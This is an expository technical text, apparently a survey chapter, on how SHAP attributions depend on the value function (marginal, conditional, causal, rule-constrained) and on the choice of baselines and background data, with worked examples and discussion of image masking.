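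Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal form by treating the model's inputs as the causes of its output. They distinguish a person's real age from the number typed into the age field. Typing in a different number doesn't change the other fields, so to find the effect of setting some fields to $x_S$, they let the remaining fields vary as they normally do, as in Equation 11. How age and occupation influence each other in the world is irrelevant, because the question is only about the model.

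On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is itself the right definition, and replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues name the work of Aas and colleagues as an example of such a replacement.

Aas and colleagues hold the opposite view. They accept the conditional expectation as the definition, point out that real features are very rarely independent, and conclude that Kernel SHAP can give completely wrong answers. To fill the blanks they propose four ways of estimating how absent features depend on present ones:

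- Assume that all features jointly follow a normal distribution.
- Keep each feature's own distribution and assume a normal form only for the dependence between features, a technique called a Gaussian copula.
- Reuse the training rows and give more weight to those that resemble the explained input on the present features.
- Combine the approaches, with weighted rows when at most three features are present and one of the two normal models otherwise.

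In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all of their alternatives were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05, with error measured as the distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models and found the marginal form far more accurate, but they measured error as the distance from $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which is the marginal answer. Each team showed that its software computes its own definition well, so neither experiment shows which definition is right.

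The two teams disagree about what "using" a feature means. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, illustrate the case for crediting unused features with redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The lender's model may give the same output when only race changes. The conditional form would still give race some credit, because race helps predict the features the model does use.

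A nonzero conditional attribution for race is useful because it shows that race carries information about the output. But it doesn't show that the lender chose neighbourhood because of its link to race, or that the model would treat two applicants differently if they differed only in race. A simple check of which features correlate with race would reveal much the same.

### Inputs that could not exist

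Critics object that the marginal form runs the model on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with an added third feature equal to the product of the first two. To evaluate the coalition of features 1 and 2, the marginal form keeps their values and draws feature 3 from other rows, so feature 3 almost never equals their product. The model's outputs on these inputs depend on how it extrapolates. Someone could also manipulate the explanation by changing these outputs without changing any prediction on real data.

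*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs in which real data lie. The paper used 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1, so they roughly agree. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features cluster around the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features.

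The marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The marginal explanations fail because the method creates new outliers. If it combines some features from a normal point near 0 with the rest from a normal point near 1, the resulting point is inconsistent, and the detector flags it before the five unusual features are added.

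This is better evidence than the earlier simulations, because the right answer comes from how the researchers built the outliers and not from either formula. But it favours the conditional form in one respect, because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distribution of their data, whereas users have to estimate it.

They also connect the conditional form to retraining. If a model outputs the true probability of a label given all the features, averaging its output over the absent features, given the present ones, yields the true probability given the present features alone. An ideal model trained on only those features would output the same number. To test this with real data, they trained a random forest to predict from ten yes/no answers about other drugs whether a person had taken LSD, and then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers.

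The comparison used attributions averaged over the dataset, which measure how much each answer adds to the model's accuracy. For the single forest, the conditional values agreed with the values from retraining, but the marginal values did not. The path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP roughly tracked the marginal values, so users who choose it to account for correlations may not get what they expect.

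Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that two models with the same outputs on real data always get the same conditional explanation. The two models in the equal-features example have different formulas, but their outputs differ only for inputs that never occur in the data. Janzing and colleagues could answer that the user asked about the formula. The marginal attribution of −2.5 does describe the altered model, which would return 11 if somebody entered (1, 0). But it is hard to defend as an explanation of why the output at (1, 1) is 1.

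### What it takes to respect the data

The conditional form requires an estimate of how the absent features are distributed for nearly all of the $2^M$ coalitions, and a dataset may not contain enough information for this. The obvious estimate averages the outputs over all training rows that match the explained input on the present features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model, when each of the explained values is unique in the data, as is common for precise measurements. The first feature to join leaves only one matching row, so it receives the whole difference in output and later features receive none. Each feature comes first equally often, so their average attributions are equal.

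In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise could cause this. Counting nearly equal values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to match, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to set that threshold.

Even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, someone has to decide which features to include as players, and Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant one changes the attributions of the others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent yes/no features, $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 half of the time, and both are 1 in the explained input. Each gets an attribution of 0.375. Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$ that the model need not use. The attribution of $A$ rises to about 0.417, while $B$ and $C$ get about 0.167 each, which is less in total than $B$ had alone.

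The same effect explains a claim by Sundararajan and Najmi that conditional attributions are not linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of their attributions. In their example, each of the two models has one player and their sum has two. If both features are players in all three games, the attributions do add up, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. The example supports Kumar and colleagues' point that attributions depend heavily on which features are counted as players.

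Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice is a "catch-22", because one form depends on outputs unrelated to real data and the other on extra modelling and a debatable list of players. They advise against using Shapley values to measure feature importance except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither form is flawed. They argue that the two suit different questions, since the marginal form is true to the model and the conditional form is true to the data. Both give the same attributions when the features are independent.

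With the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), and features that are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal attributions are always 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have correlation $\rho$, the conditional ones are

$$1, \qquad 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

The stronger the correlation, the more evenly the two features share their credit of 5.

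Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with loans. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict default, then ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell far more when they used the marginal ranking than when they used the conditional one. With this kind of model, that outcome was certain in advance, since the marginal attribution $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ is exactly how much the log odds of default fall when feature $i$ moves to its average. The test does show that the two rankings differ enough to matter to an applicant, but it assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing anything else about them.

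The second purpose is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it gave some credit to genes the model had dropped but that were correlated with ones it kept.

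They could get the same benefit without the conditional form. An Elastic Net, a related regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal SHAP. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional form took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who cares about the data rather than one particular model can choose a model that is easier to explain.

Chen and colleagues think the marginal form suits most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model. Their distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data settles much of the dispute between Janzing and Aas, who were answering different questions. It is a weaker answer to the objections of Kumar and colleagues, because attributions that are true to the model still depend on how it extrapolates, and being true to the data still requires choosing which features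 count as players.

As a long-term solution, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the inputs in terms of independent factors, which would remove the conflict. The choice of simplified features would also matter more, because the reader would need to understand those factors.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead bases the values of absent features on what would happen in the world if somebody set the present features to their values. The result depends on why the features are correlated. If they share a common cause, changing one doesn't affect the other, and the result is the marginal form. If each influences the other in a cycle, the result is the conditional form. If one causes the other, the attributions depend on the direction. In the equal-features example with $f = x_1$, they are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but 0.25 each if $x_2$ causes $x_1$.

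This resolves the conflict only for users who know the causal structure. Kumar and colleagues raise that objection to a related method, which counts only the orders that add causes before their effects. They consider its sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

### Filling the blanks only with valid values

Some recent methods try to exclude impossible inputs without a full model of how the features depend on one another. ManifoldShap, from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keeps filled-in inputs within an estimated region of realistic data. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses the rules of the database the data came from.

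One example is a rejected loan applicant aged 35 whose record lists the life stage "middle". In this database, age determines life stage. Kernel SHAP does not apply that rule, so it combines the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant. It gives life stage the largest attribution, +0.23. RelShap uses only combinations that satisfy the rules, so fixing the age at 35 also fixes the life stage. The attribution of life stage falls to exactly zero, and age becomes the most important feature. All attributions in this comparison are computed exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

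RelShap draws absent features from the background data on the condition that the completed input $(x_S, X_{\bar S})$ satisfies a set of rules $\Sigma$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \text{ satisfies } \Sigma\bigr].$$

Without any rules, this is the marginal form. The rules can come from the database's design, from the query that produced the table, or from patterns in the table. They can require that one column determine another, that a region allow only certain currencies, or that exactly one column of a one-hot group contain a 1. The last kind would exclude the person with two occupations from the earlier salary example.

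The rules also save time. If age determines life stage, the coalition of age alone has the same valid completions as that of age and life stage, so the software evaluates only one of them and reuses the result. This doesn't change the attributions. Lee and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with four kinds of model. They report that in controlled tests with a known answer, it identified the dominant feature where Kernel SHAP, conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap did not.

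RelShap gives zero to life stage, but it does not give zero to every unused feature, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In the equal-features example, a rule that $x_1$ and $x_2$ must match leaves only one possible value for either feature once the other is known. Under the definition above, RelShap then gives 0.25 to each feature, including the one the model ignores, just as the conditional form does. It also gives the same values for the altered model, since the rule excludes (1, 0). Where the rules are strict, RelShap therefore treats unused features as the conditional form does. Where features are correlated but no rule connects them, it behaves like the marginal form and can still produce unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old surgeon.

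An optional mode of RelShap also traces each row back to the original database records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age also fixes that person's employment and total transactions. This resembles the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found with unique values. Age determines employment here only because the database has no second 35-year-old. Adding one with a different job would change the explanation even if the model stayed the same.

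## How the choice of baseline changes the attributions

After defining what it means for a feature to be absent, someone still has to choose the replacement values, either by setting fixed values or by picking the rows of a background dataset. The effect of this choice on the attributions is easiest to see in a linear model.

### Three effects in a linear model

Suppose $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and a single input $r$ serves as the baseline. When feature $i$ switches on, its value goes from $r_i$ to $x_i$ and the output changes by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, whichever other features are present. Every order of arrival gives the same change, so

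$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - r_i), \qquad \phi_0 = b + \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

Suppose a model estimates a salary as 10,000 dollars plus 2,000 for each year of education and 500 for each year of age. For a 40-year-old with 16 years of education, it estimates 62,000 dollars.

| Baseline person | Base value | Education | Age | Total to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years of education, aged 0 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 52,000 |
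| 12 years of education, aged 40 | 54,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 18 years of education, aged 30 | 61,000 | −4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Age gets an attribution of zero when the baseline person is also 40, because the two people don't differ in age. The model still uses age, and each year is still worth 500 dollars. The same holds for nonlinear models, as explained earlier.

Education has a positive attribution against a baseline of 12 years and a negative one against a baseline of 18. In a linear model, the sign flips exactly when the baseline passes the person's own value. It can therefore be true, for the same person and the same model, that education raised the estimate relative to one baseline and lowered it relative to another.

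The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, which here ranges from 1,000 to 52,000 dollars depending on the baseline. With the 30-year-old as the baseline, the two attributions are each several times larger in magnitude than their total and mostly cancel. As a percentage of that total, the attribution to age would be 500%.

The base value must also change with the baseline, but the SHAP paper's formula for linear models keeps it at $b$. With that formula, if the second baseline person were the average, the explanation would add up to 18,000 dollars instead of 62,000.

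Changing the baseline from $r$ to $r'$ changes the attribution of feature $i$ by $w_i(r_i - r'_i)$, which is the same amount for everyone. The difference between two people's attributions for the same feature is therefore the same under any shared baseline. For example, if one person has three more years of education than another, their education attributions differ by 6,000 dollars. The ranking of features within one explanation, however, can change with the baseline. Education has a larger attribution than age in the first two rows of the table, but a smaller one in the third.

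### The product with other baselines

In a model with interactions, the attribution of one feature also depends on the baseline value of another. For the product $f = x_1 x_2$, the two-feature Shapley formula simplifies to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (x_2 - r_2)(x_1 + r_1).$$

At the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, this gives:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total to share |
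|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| (1, −5) | −5 | −1 | 12 | 11 |

Three of these baselines set the first feature to 1, but its attribution is 2, 3.5 or −1, depending on the second feature's baseline value. It can be negative even though the first feature is above its baseline value and the model multiplies it by 3. If the first feature changes to its input value while the second is still at −5, the output falls from −5 to −10. If it changes after the second, the output rises from 3 to 6. The average of these changes, −5 and +3, is −1.

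The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) have the same output and the same total to share, but they divide it as 3 and 3 or as 0 and 6. In fact, every baseline of the form $(r_1, 0)$ has an output of 0, and its attributions are

$$\phi_1 = 3 - 1.5\,r_1, \qquad \phi_2 = 3 + 1.5\,r_1.$$

Since $r_1$ can be any number, so can the attribution of feature 1, while the base value stays at 0 and the total stays at 6. A reader who sees only the base value next to a SHAP explanation can't work out which baseline produced it.

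### Averaging over several baselines

Under the marginal value function, each coalition's value is an average over the background rows. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts coalition values with fixed weights, so the averaging carries over to its result. With background rows $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(K)}$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_i\bigl(r^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $\phi_i(r^{(k)})$ is the attribution with row $k$ as the only baseline. Chen and colleagues point out this equivalence in their survey of algorithms. It means that everything in the two tables above still applies, row by row, inside an explanation that uses a background dataset.

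For the product, let the background consist of the rows (0, 0) and (1, 4). The attributions are 3 and 3 with the first row as the baseline, and 3.5 and −1.5 with the second, so the averages are 3.25 and 0.75. Averaging the two rows into a single baseline, (0.5, 2), might save time, but it gives different attributions, 3.75 and 1.25.

| Baseline | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
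| (0, 0) and (1, 4), attributions averaged | 2 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| Their mean input, (0.5, 2) | 1 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

Both attributions differ by 0.5, and for this model the reason is simple. In the background, the two features are high together and low together, with a covariance of 1. The mean input keeps each feature's average but loses that connection. Averaging the formula for the product over the background rows gives

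$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(x_1 - m_1)(x_2 + m_2) - \operatorname{cov}(r_1, r_2)\bigr],$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the background means, and $\phi_2$ loses the same half of the covariance. In a linear model there is no product term for the covariance to enter, so the two procedures agree.

Averaging over a background dataset can also hide effects that cancel. Suppose the background contains (0, 0) once and (1, 4) twice. The second feature's attribution is then (3 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3 = 0, even though switching that feature on changes the output against every row. A zero against a single baseline often means that the person matches the baseline, but against a background dataset it can mean that the person is above some rows and below others. You would need the separate attributions to see this.

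### When zero changes its meaning

When analysts set absent features to zero, as many do because it seems neutral, the attributions depend on how the data encode each feature. Chen and colleagues illustrate this by explaining the output for a man from a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data encode men as 0, but −10 if they encode men as 1. The two versions of the model give the same output for every person.

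The linear formula accounts for both numbers. One version of the model adds 10 for women, and the other starts 10 higher and subtracts 10 for men. Under the first coding the all-zeros baseline is a man, and under the second it is a woman. Compared with a man, being a man changes nothing, and compared with a woman it lowers the output by 10. Both attributions are correct, but an auditor who sees only the first might conclude that the model treats men and women alike. (The baseline person is also zero inches tall and weighs nothing, under either coding.)

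If the baseline is the average person, the attributions don't depend on how gender is coded. If half of the people in the data are women, the man's gender attribution is $10 \times (0 - 0.5) = -5$ under one coding and $-10 \times (1 - 0.5) = -5$ under the other. Height and weight get zero attribution because the man is average in both. Chen and colleagues object that the average gender is half male and half female, which nobody in the data is, and that the problem is worse for categories with more than two values.

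In a linear model, a baseline person with the average gender value gives the same attributions as averaging over real men and women. In a decision tree, the two can differ. Suppose 40% of the people are women, recorded as 1 in the gender column, and the tree adds 10 if that column is above 0.5. The average value of 0.4 is below the threshold, so the tree treats the average person as a man. Gender's attribution is then 0 for a man and +10 for a woman. Averaging the tree's output over the actual people instead gives a baseline of 4, so the attributions are −4 and +6.

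Rescaling a feature also changes what a zero baseline represents. Analysts often standardise numerical columns by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that zero represents the column's mean. In a dataset of employees, a zero baseline can therefore represent someone with an age of zero and no education if the columns are unscaled, or an employee with average values if they are standardised. That scaling decision is made before anyone considers how to explain the model.

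### Testing baselines by masking features

The examples so far show that baselines matter, but not which ones work better in practice. An early comparison on tabular data comes from Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They used five datasets, from 11 features describing criminal defendants to 561 features computed from motion sensors. They also used four attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, and tried six kinds of baseline:

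- a constant, such as zero;
- the average over a sample of training rows;
- the row farthest from the explained one;
- random values drawn evenly from each feature's range;
- the explained row with random noise added;
- a blurred copy of the explained row, in which neighbouring columns blend together.

Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so for the blurred baseline they shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results.

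Haug and colleagues scored each baseline by replacing the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measuring how far the classifier's F1 score fell. A steep fall meant that the classifier needed those features, so the baseline scored well. The farthest row and the evenly drawn values often did little or no better than a random baseline. The other four did reasonably well, though none was best in every test. On a dataset of credit-card fraud, all of them performed equally well. The researchers suggest that attributions are better at identifying important features when the baseline resembles the data.

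That may be right, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numerical columns were standardised before training. If the constant was zero, it was also the average of each of those columns, so its similar performance to the averaged baseline is unsurprising. The result doesn't show that zero is a good baseline for raw data.

The success of the added-noise baseline is more troubling. In a linear model, $x_i - r_i$ is then just the noise. The attribution $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ has a random sign, and its typical size depends on the weight $w_i$ and the amount of noise, not on the person's own value. Such attributions can show which features the model is sensitive to, but they can't explain why the model gave this person this output. They may still score well on the test, because it also replaces features with noise and so measures sensitivity. Haug and colleagues themselves warn that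 masking tests ignore interactions between features.

Their paper also separates static baselines, which are the same for every explained row, from dynamic ones, which depend on the row. The distinction matters when comparing explanations. In a linear model, the education attributions of two people differ by a fixed amount per year of education only if both have the same baseline. If a bank compared each applicant with the applicant farthest from them, two people with equal incomes could get different income attributions from the same model.

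### Drawing the background again

A background dataset is usually a random sample of the training data, and another sample gives somewhat different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by keeping the trained model and the explained input fixed, drawing five background samples of 100 rows each, and comparing the resulting explanations in pairs.

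The results depended heavily on the dataset. For a neural network trained to predict serious payment problems among borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. For 67.7% of the 9,000 borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, about German loan applicants and diabetes patients, the top feature differed between two runs in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons, respectively.

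The attributions themselves changed little. Almost no pair of runs differed, by the ordinary distance between two lists of attributions, by more than a reference level that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly generated attributions. But when several features have similar attributions, a small shift can reorder them. This matters because people usually read an explanation as a ranking.

This variation was extreme for one German applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the runs. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

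The averaging formula explains where this variation comes from and how to reduce it. An explanation with $K$ randomly drawn rows is an average of $K$ single-baseline attributions. If these have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across the full dataset, then

$$\text{typical sampling error of } \phi_i \approx \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

In the product example with equal numbers of (0, 0) and (1, 4), the second feature's attribution is either 3 or −1.5, so $\sigma_2 = 2.25$. With 100 rows drawn at random, the typical error is about 0.23 around the correct value of 0.75. The first feature's attribution is either 3 or 3.5, so its typical error is about 0.03. Using four times as many rows halves both errors. In the borrower data, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

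Kernel SHAP's attributions can also vary between runs because it samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate, and a larger background cannot remove this variation. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP with the entire training set as the background, so that every run used the same rows. On the diabetes data, which have 8 features and 256 coalitions, the disagreement between runs disappeared. On the German data, which have 16 features, Kernel SHAP could evaluate only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions, and the neural networks' top-three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons under most settings.

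For this reason, Hwang and colleagues don't claim that the background caused all the variation they found. The background was probably the main cause in the borrower data, because 10 features have 1,024 coalitions and Kernel SHAP could evaluate them all.

### Stable attributions for a different background

A popular alternative to sampling random rows is to group the training data into clusters with the K-means algorithm and use one representative of each cluster, weighted by the cluster's size. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared each method's explanations with a reference explanation that used the full training data as its background. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with ordinary random samples.

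The product example shows how a method can give consistent attributions that are far from the full-background answer, which here is 3.25 and 0.75. Summarising the rows (0, 0) and (1, 4) by their centre, (0.5, 2), gives 3.75 and 1.25 on every run, so repeating the calculation doesn't reduce the error. Drawing one of the two rows at random is much less stable, giving 3 and 3 on some runs and 3.5 and −1.5 on others, but the results average out to the full-background answer.

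The SHAP software's version of the shortcut rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data. This prevents a gender value between two categories, but the rounded values can still form a combination that appears in no real row.

Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of what SHAP estimates. On that view, K-means gives attributions for a compressed background, so their difference from the reference attributions is not simply an error. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it is little help to users who chose K-means to save time and wanted attributions with their training data as the background.

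Suppose one analyst fills in absent features with values from all loan applicants, and another uses only approved applicants. If their attributions differ, larger samples will shrink the part of the difference that comes from sampling. The rest will remain even if both analysts use every row they have, because one set of attributions compares the applicant with everyone who applied and the other with only those who were approved. Repeating the calculation can put a margin of error around either set, but it doesn't settle which comparison the applicant should see.

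In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning across methods, using a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system. This system is chaotic and has three variables, and its equations are known, so they can compute reference explanations from them. They use a different reference for methods whose baseline the user chooses, including SHAP, than for methods with a built-in baseline. They conclude that the families of methods measure different things rather than approximating one true explanation.

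### High faithfulness scores for unrelated attributions

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that predict physical fields, and one of its experiments clearly separates the effect of the baseline from sampling noise. The network in this experiment receives a map of a material's permeability, which is how easily fluid passes through it, and predicts the fluid's pressure at each point. Each grid cell of the map is a separate feature that can be present or absent.

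The paper compares two baselines for an absent cell's permeability. Zero makes the cell block the flow completely, while the map's average makes it ordinary material. With 1,024 cells, the two sets of attributions for the same predictions had a median correlation of −0.24. In the paper's example, the zero baseline gave most of the credit to the cells around the point whose pressure the network was predicting, because blocking those cells cuts the point off. With the average baseline, the credit spread over the whole map.

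In a second problem, about a substance that spreads through a material and sticks to it, the median correlation between the two explanations was −0.02, so they could easily be mistaken for explanations of different models.

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Stiller and colleagues ran the network 300,000 times for each of these sets of attributions. They also computed attributions with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input and doesn't sample coalitions. When both methods used the same baseline, the median correlation between their attributions was at least 0.95 in all four cases, whereas changing the baseline within one method gave unrelated results.

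Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline has no meaningful influence on reported faithfulness, the usual check of attribution quality. They measure faithfulness by drawing 10,000 random coalitions and testing how well the summed attributions of the present cells predict the network's output for each coalition. A perfect score is 1. For the pressure network with 1,024 cells, their own fast explainer scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the average baseline. On the second problem, the scores were 0.994 and 0.915.

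The linear model shows why such a score can't help anyone choose a baseline. When the test runs the model on a coalition, it fills the absent features with the same baseline that the attributions used. In a linear model, the base value plus the attributions of the present features then equals the output exactly, whatever the coalition or baseline. All three explanations in the salary table would score a perfect 1, including the one that compares a 40-year-old graduate with a newborn. A high score shows only that a sum of separate contributions describes the model's outputs well once the baseline is fixed.

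Stiller and colleagues advise users to report the baseline with the attributions. They use zero by default because it is easy to interpret, but they recommend an average where zero is not an admissible value, as with permeability or density. In their heat equations, a temperature of zero means that a cell has no heat. The average of the temperature fields is also close to zero, so the two baselines are almost the same in that case.

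## Absent parts of images and text

In the permeability maps, a missing cell became either a solid obstacle or ordinary material, and the network reacted to whichever it received. Almost every replacement causes the same problem in photographs and sentences. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) say this happens because a baseline has to be a valid input. Any value that stands for "missing" can therefore also occur in real data. A black patch can be a hidden part of a photograph or a black cat, and the classifier receives the same pixels in both cases.

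### Regions that already match the fill

SHAP assigns zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. If absent parts of an image are filled with black, a penguin's black back gets no credit for the answer "penguin", no matter how much the classifier relies on it. The same happens to the white belly if the fill is white.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined this choice for image classifiers. They used integrated gradients instead of SHAP, and concluded that each baseline makes its own assumption about what a missing pixel is and can change the interpretation considerably. Their work carries over to SHAP in at least one respect. Integrated gradients gives pixel $i$ the attribution

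$$(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

and the factor in front is zero wherever the pixel matches the baseline. The two methods can divide the rest of the output differently, but they are blind to the same pixels.

An experiment by Ancona and colleagues shows how much attributions can depend on the baseline. They scaled images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1, and they used zero as the baseline, so a missing pixel was mid-grey. For one image of the digit 0, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle. This is sensible, because ink there would suggest a different digit. If they had used the background value as the baseline, the empty space would have received attributions of exactly zero.

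Ancona and colleagues give one argument for a zero baseline. If a network has no constant terms and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of zero for every class, and other networks often give outputs close to zero. They call a zero baseline reasonable but arbitrary. Their argument covers only the input with every feature hidden, but SHAP also requires outputs for all the inputs with only some features hidden.

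### Six fills for one picture

Suppose a picture has a dark left half, with brightness 0, and a light right half, with brightness 1. A model measures contrast as the absolute difference in brightness between the halves, so its output is 1. Each half has its own switch. The table gives the model's output for each coalition and the resulting attributions.

| Fill for a hidden half | Both hidden | Only dark half shown | Only light half shown | Dark half gets | Light half gets |
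|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (the mean) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light blur | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random brightness, averaged | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Copy of the visible half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model treats the two halves alike, but one half gets all the credit when hidden parts are filled with black, and the other gets it all when they are filled with white. The model outputs 0 when both halves are hidden, whether the fill is black, white or grey, so you can't choose between them by checking for a neutral output.

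Grey works well here because both halves are equally far from it. In a photograph, it has the same defect as black, since any part that is already mid-grey gets no attribution. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that filling absent parts with zero or the mean also puts artificial content into an image, such as uniform black or grey dots.

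The blur in the table mixes three quarters of each half's own brightness with a quarter of the other's. Half of the contrast remains when both halves are supposedly absent, so SHAP distributes only 0.5. As Qin and colleagues also point out, blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad areas of light and dark. It removes much of the information used by a classifier that recognises fur by its texture, but very little of that used by one that responds to a blue sky. A stronger blur would remove more, and in this example a complete blur gives the same result as mid-grey.

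Random brightness erases the original content, including broad patterns, but adds new contrast. Two random halves differ by a third on average, and the model can't distinguish this from a real difference between dark and light. In a photograph, random pixels would add a speckled texture, which may also affect a classifier's output.

Copying the visible half is a crude form of infill, which replaces a hidden region with something that fits its surroundings. (When both halves are hidden, there is nothing to copy, so the table assumes a uniform picture.) Infill avoids the hard edges of a black square. A generator trained on photographs can fit the surroundings better, but it may also restore what was hidden. Suppose every picture in its training data has one dark half and one light half. A good generator given only the dark half will fill in a light one. The contrast is then 1 for every coalition,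 so both attributions are zero.

For the same reason, hiding a dog's ear may change nothing if the generator paints another ear. Such a generator approximates the conditional value function, with the advantages and drawbacks described earlier. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues mentioned an early method of this kind, which averages over plausible contents for each patch. They wrote that it could take hours for a single image and was only marginally better than a fixed baseline. Today's image generators may improve on the baseline by more.

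### Hiding half the image

The attributions depend on how much of the image is hidden at one time, as well as on the fill. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and recorded how the output changed. The resulting heat map was concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square probably leaves enough of the object visible for the network to still recognise it.

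Because the Shapley formula weights all coalition sizes equally, SHAP hides half of the other regions on average. If a photograph is divided into 50 regions and hidden regions are filled with black, the model typically receives an image with about 25 regions blacked out, which is unlike anything in an ordinary training set.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that makeshift replacements such as black pixels can bias the tools people use to find faults in a model, and they show that the effect depends on the type of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid, so every pixel needs a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a token (one item in a list). In principle it can run on a shorter list, so absent patches can be left out instead of filled with a colour. Jain and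 colleagues found that this more natural form of absence avoids the biases and makes debugging more reliable.

Leaving patches out distinguishes a hidden region from a black one. If a transformer was trained only on complete images, its output on half an image is still an extrapolation, but the input is less misleading than one with the missing patches blacked out.

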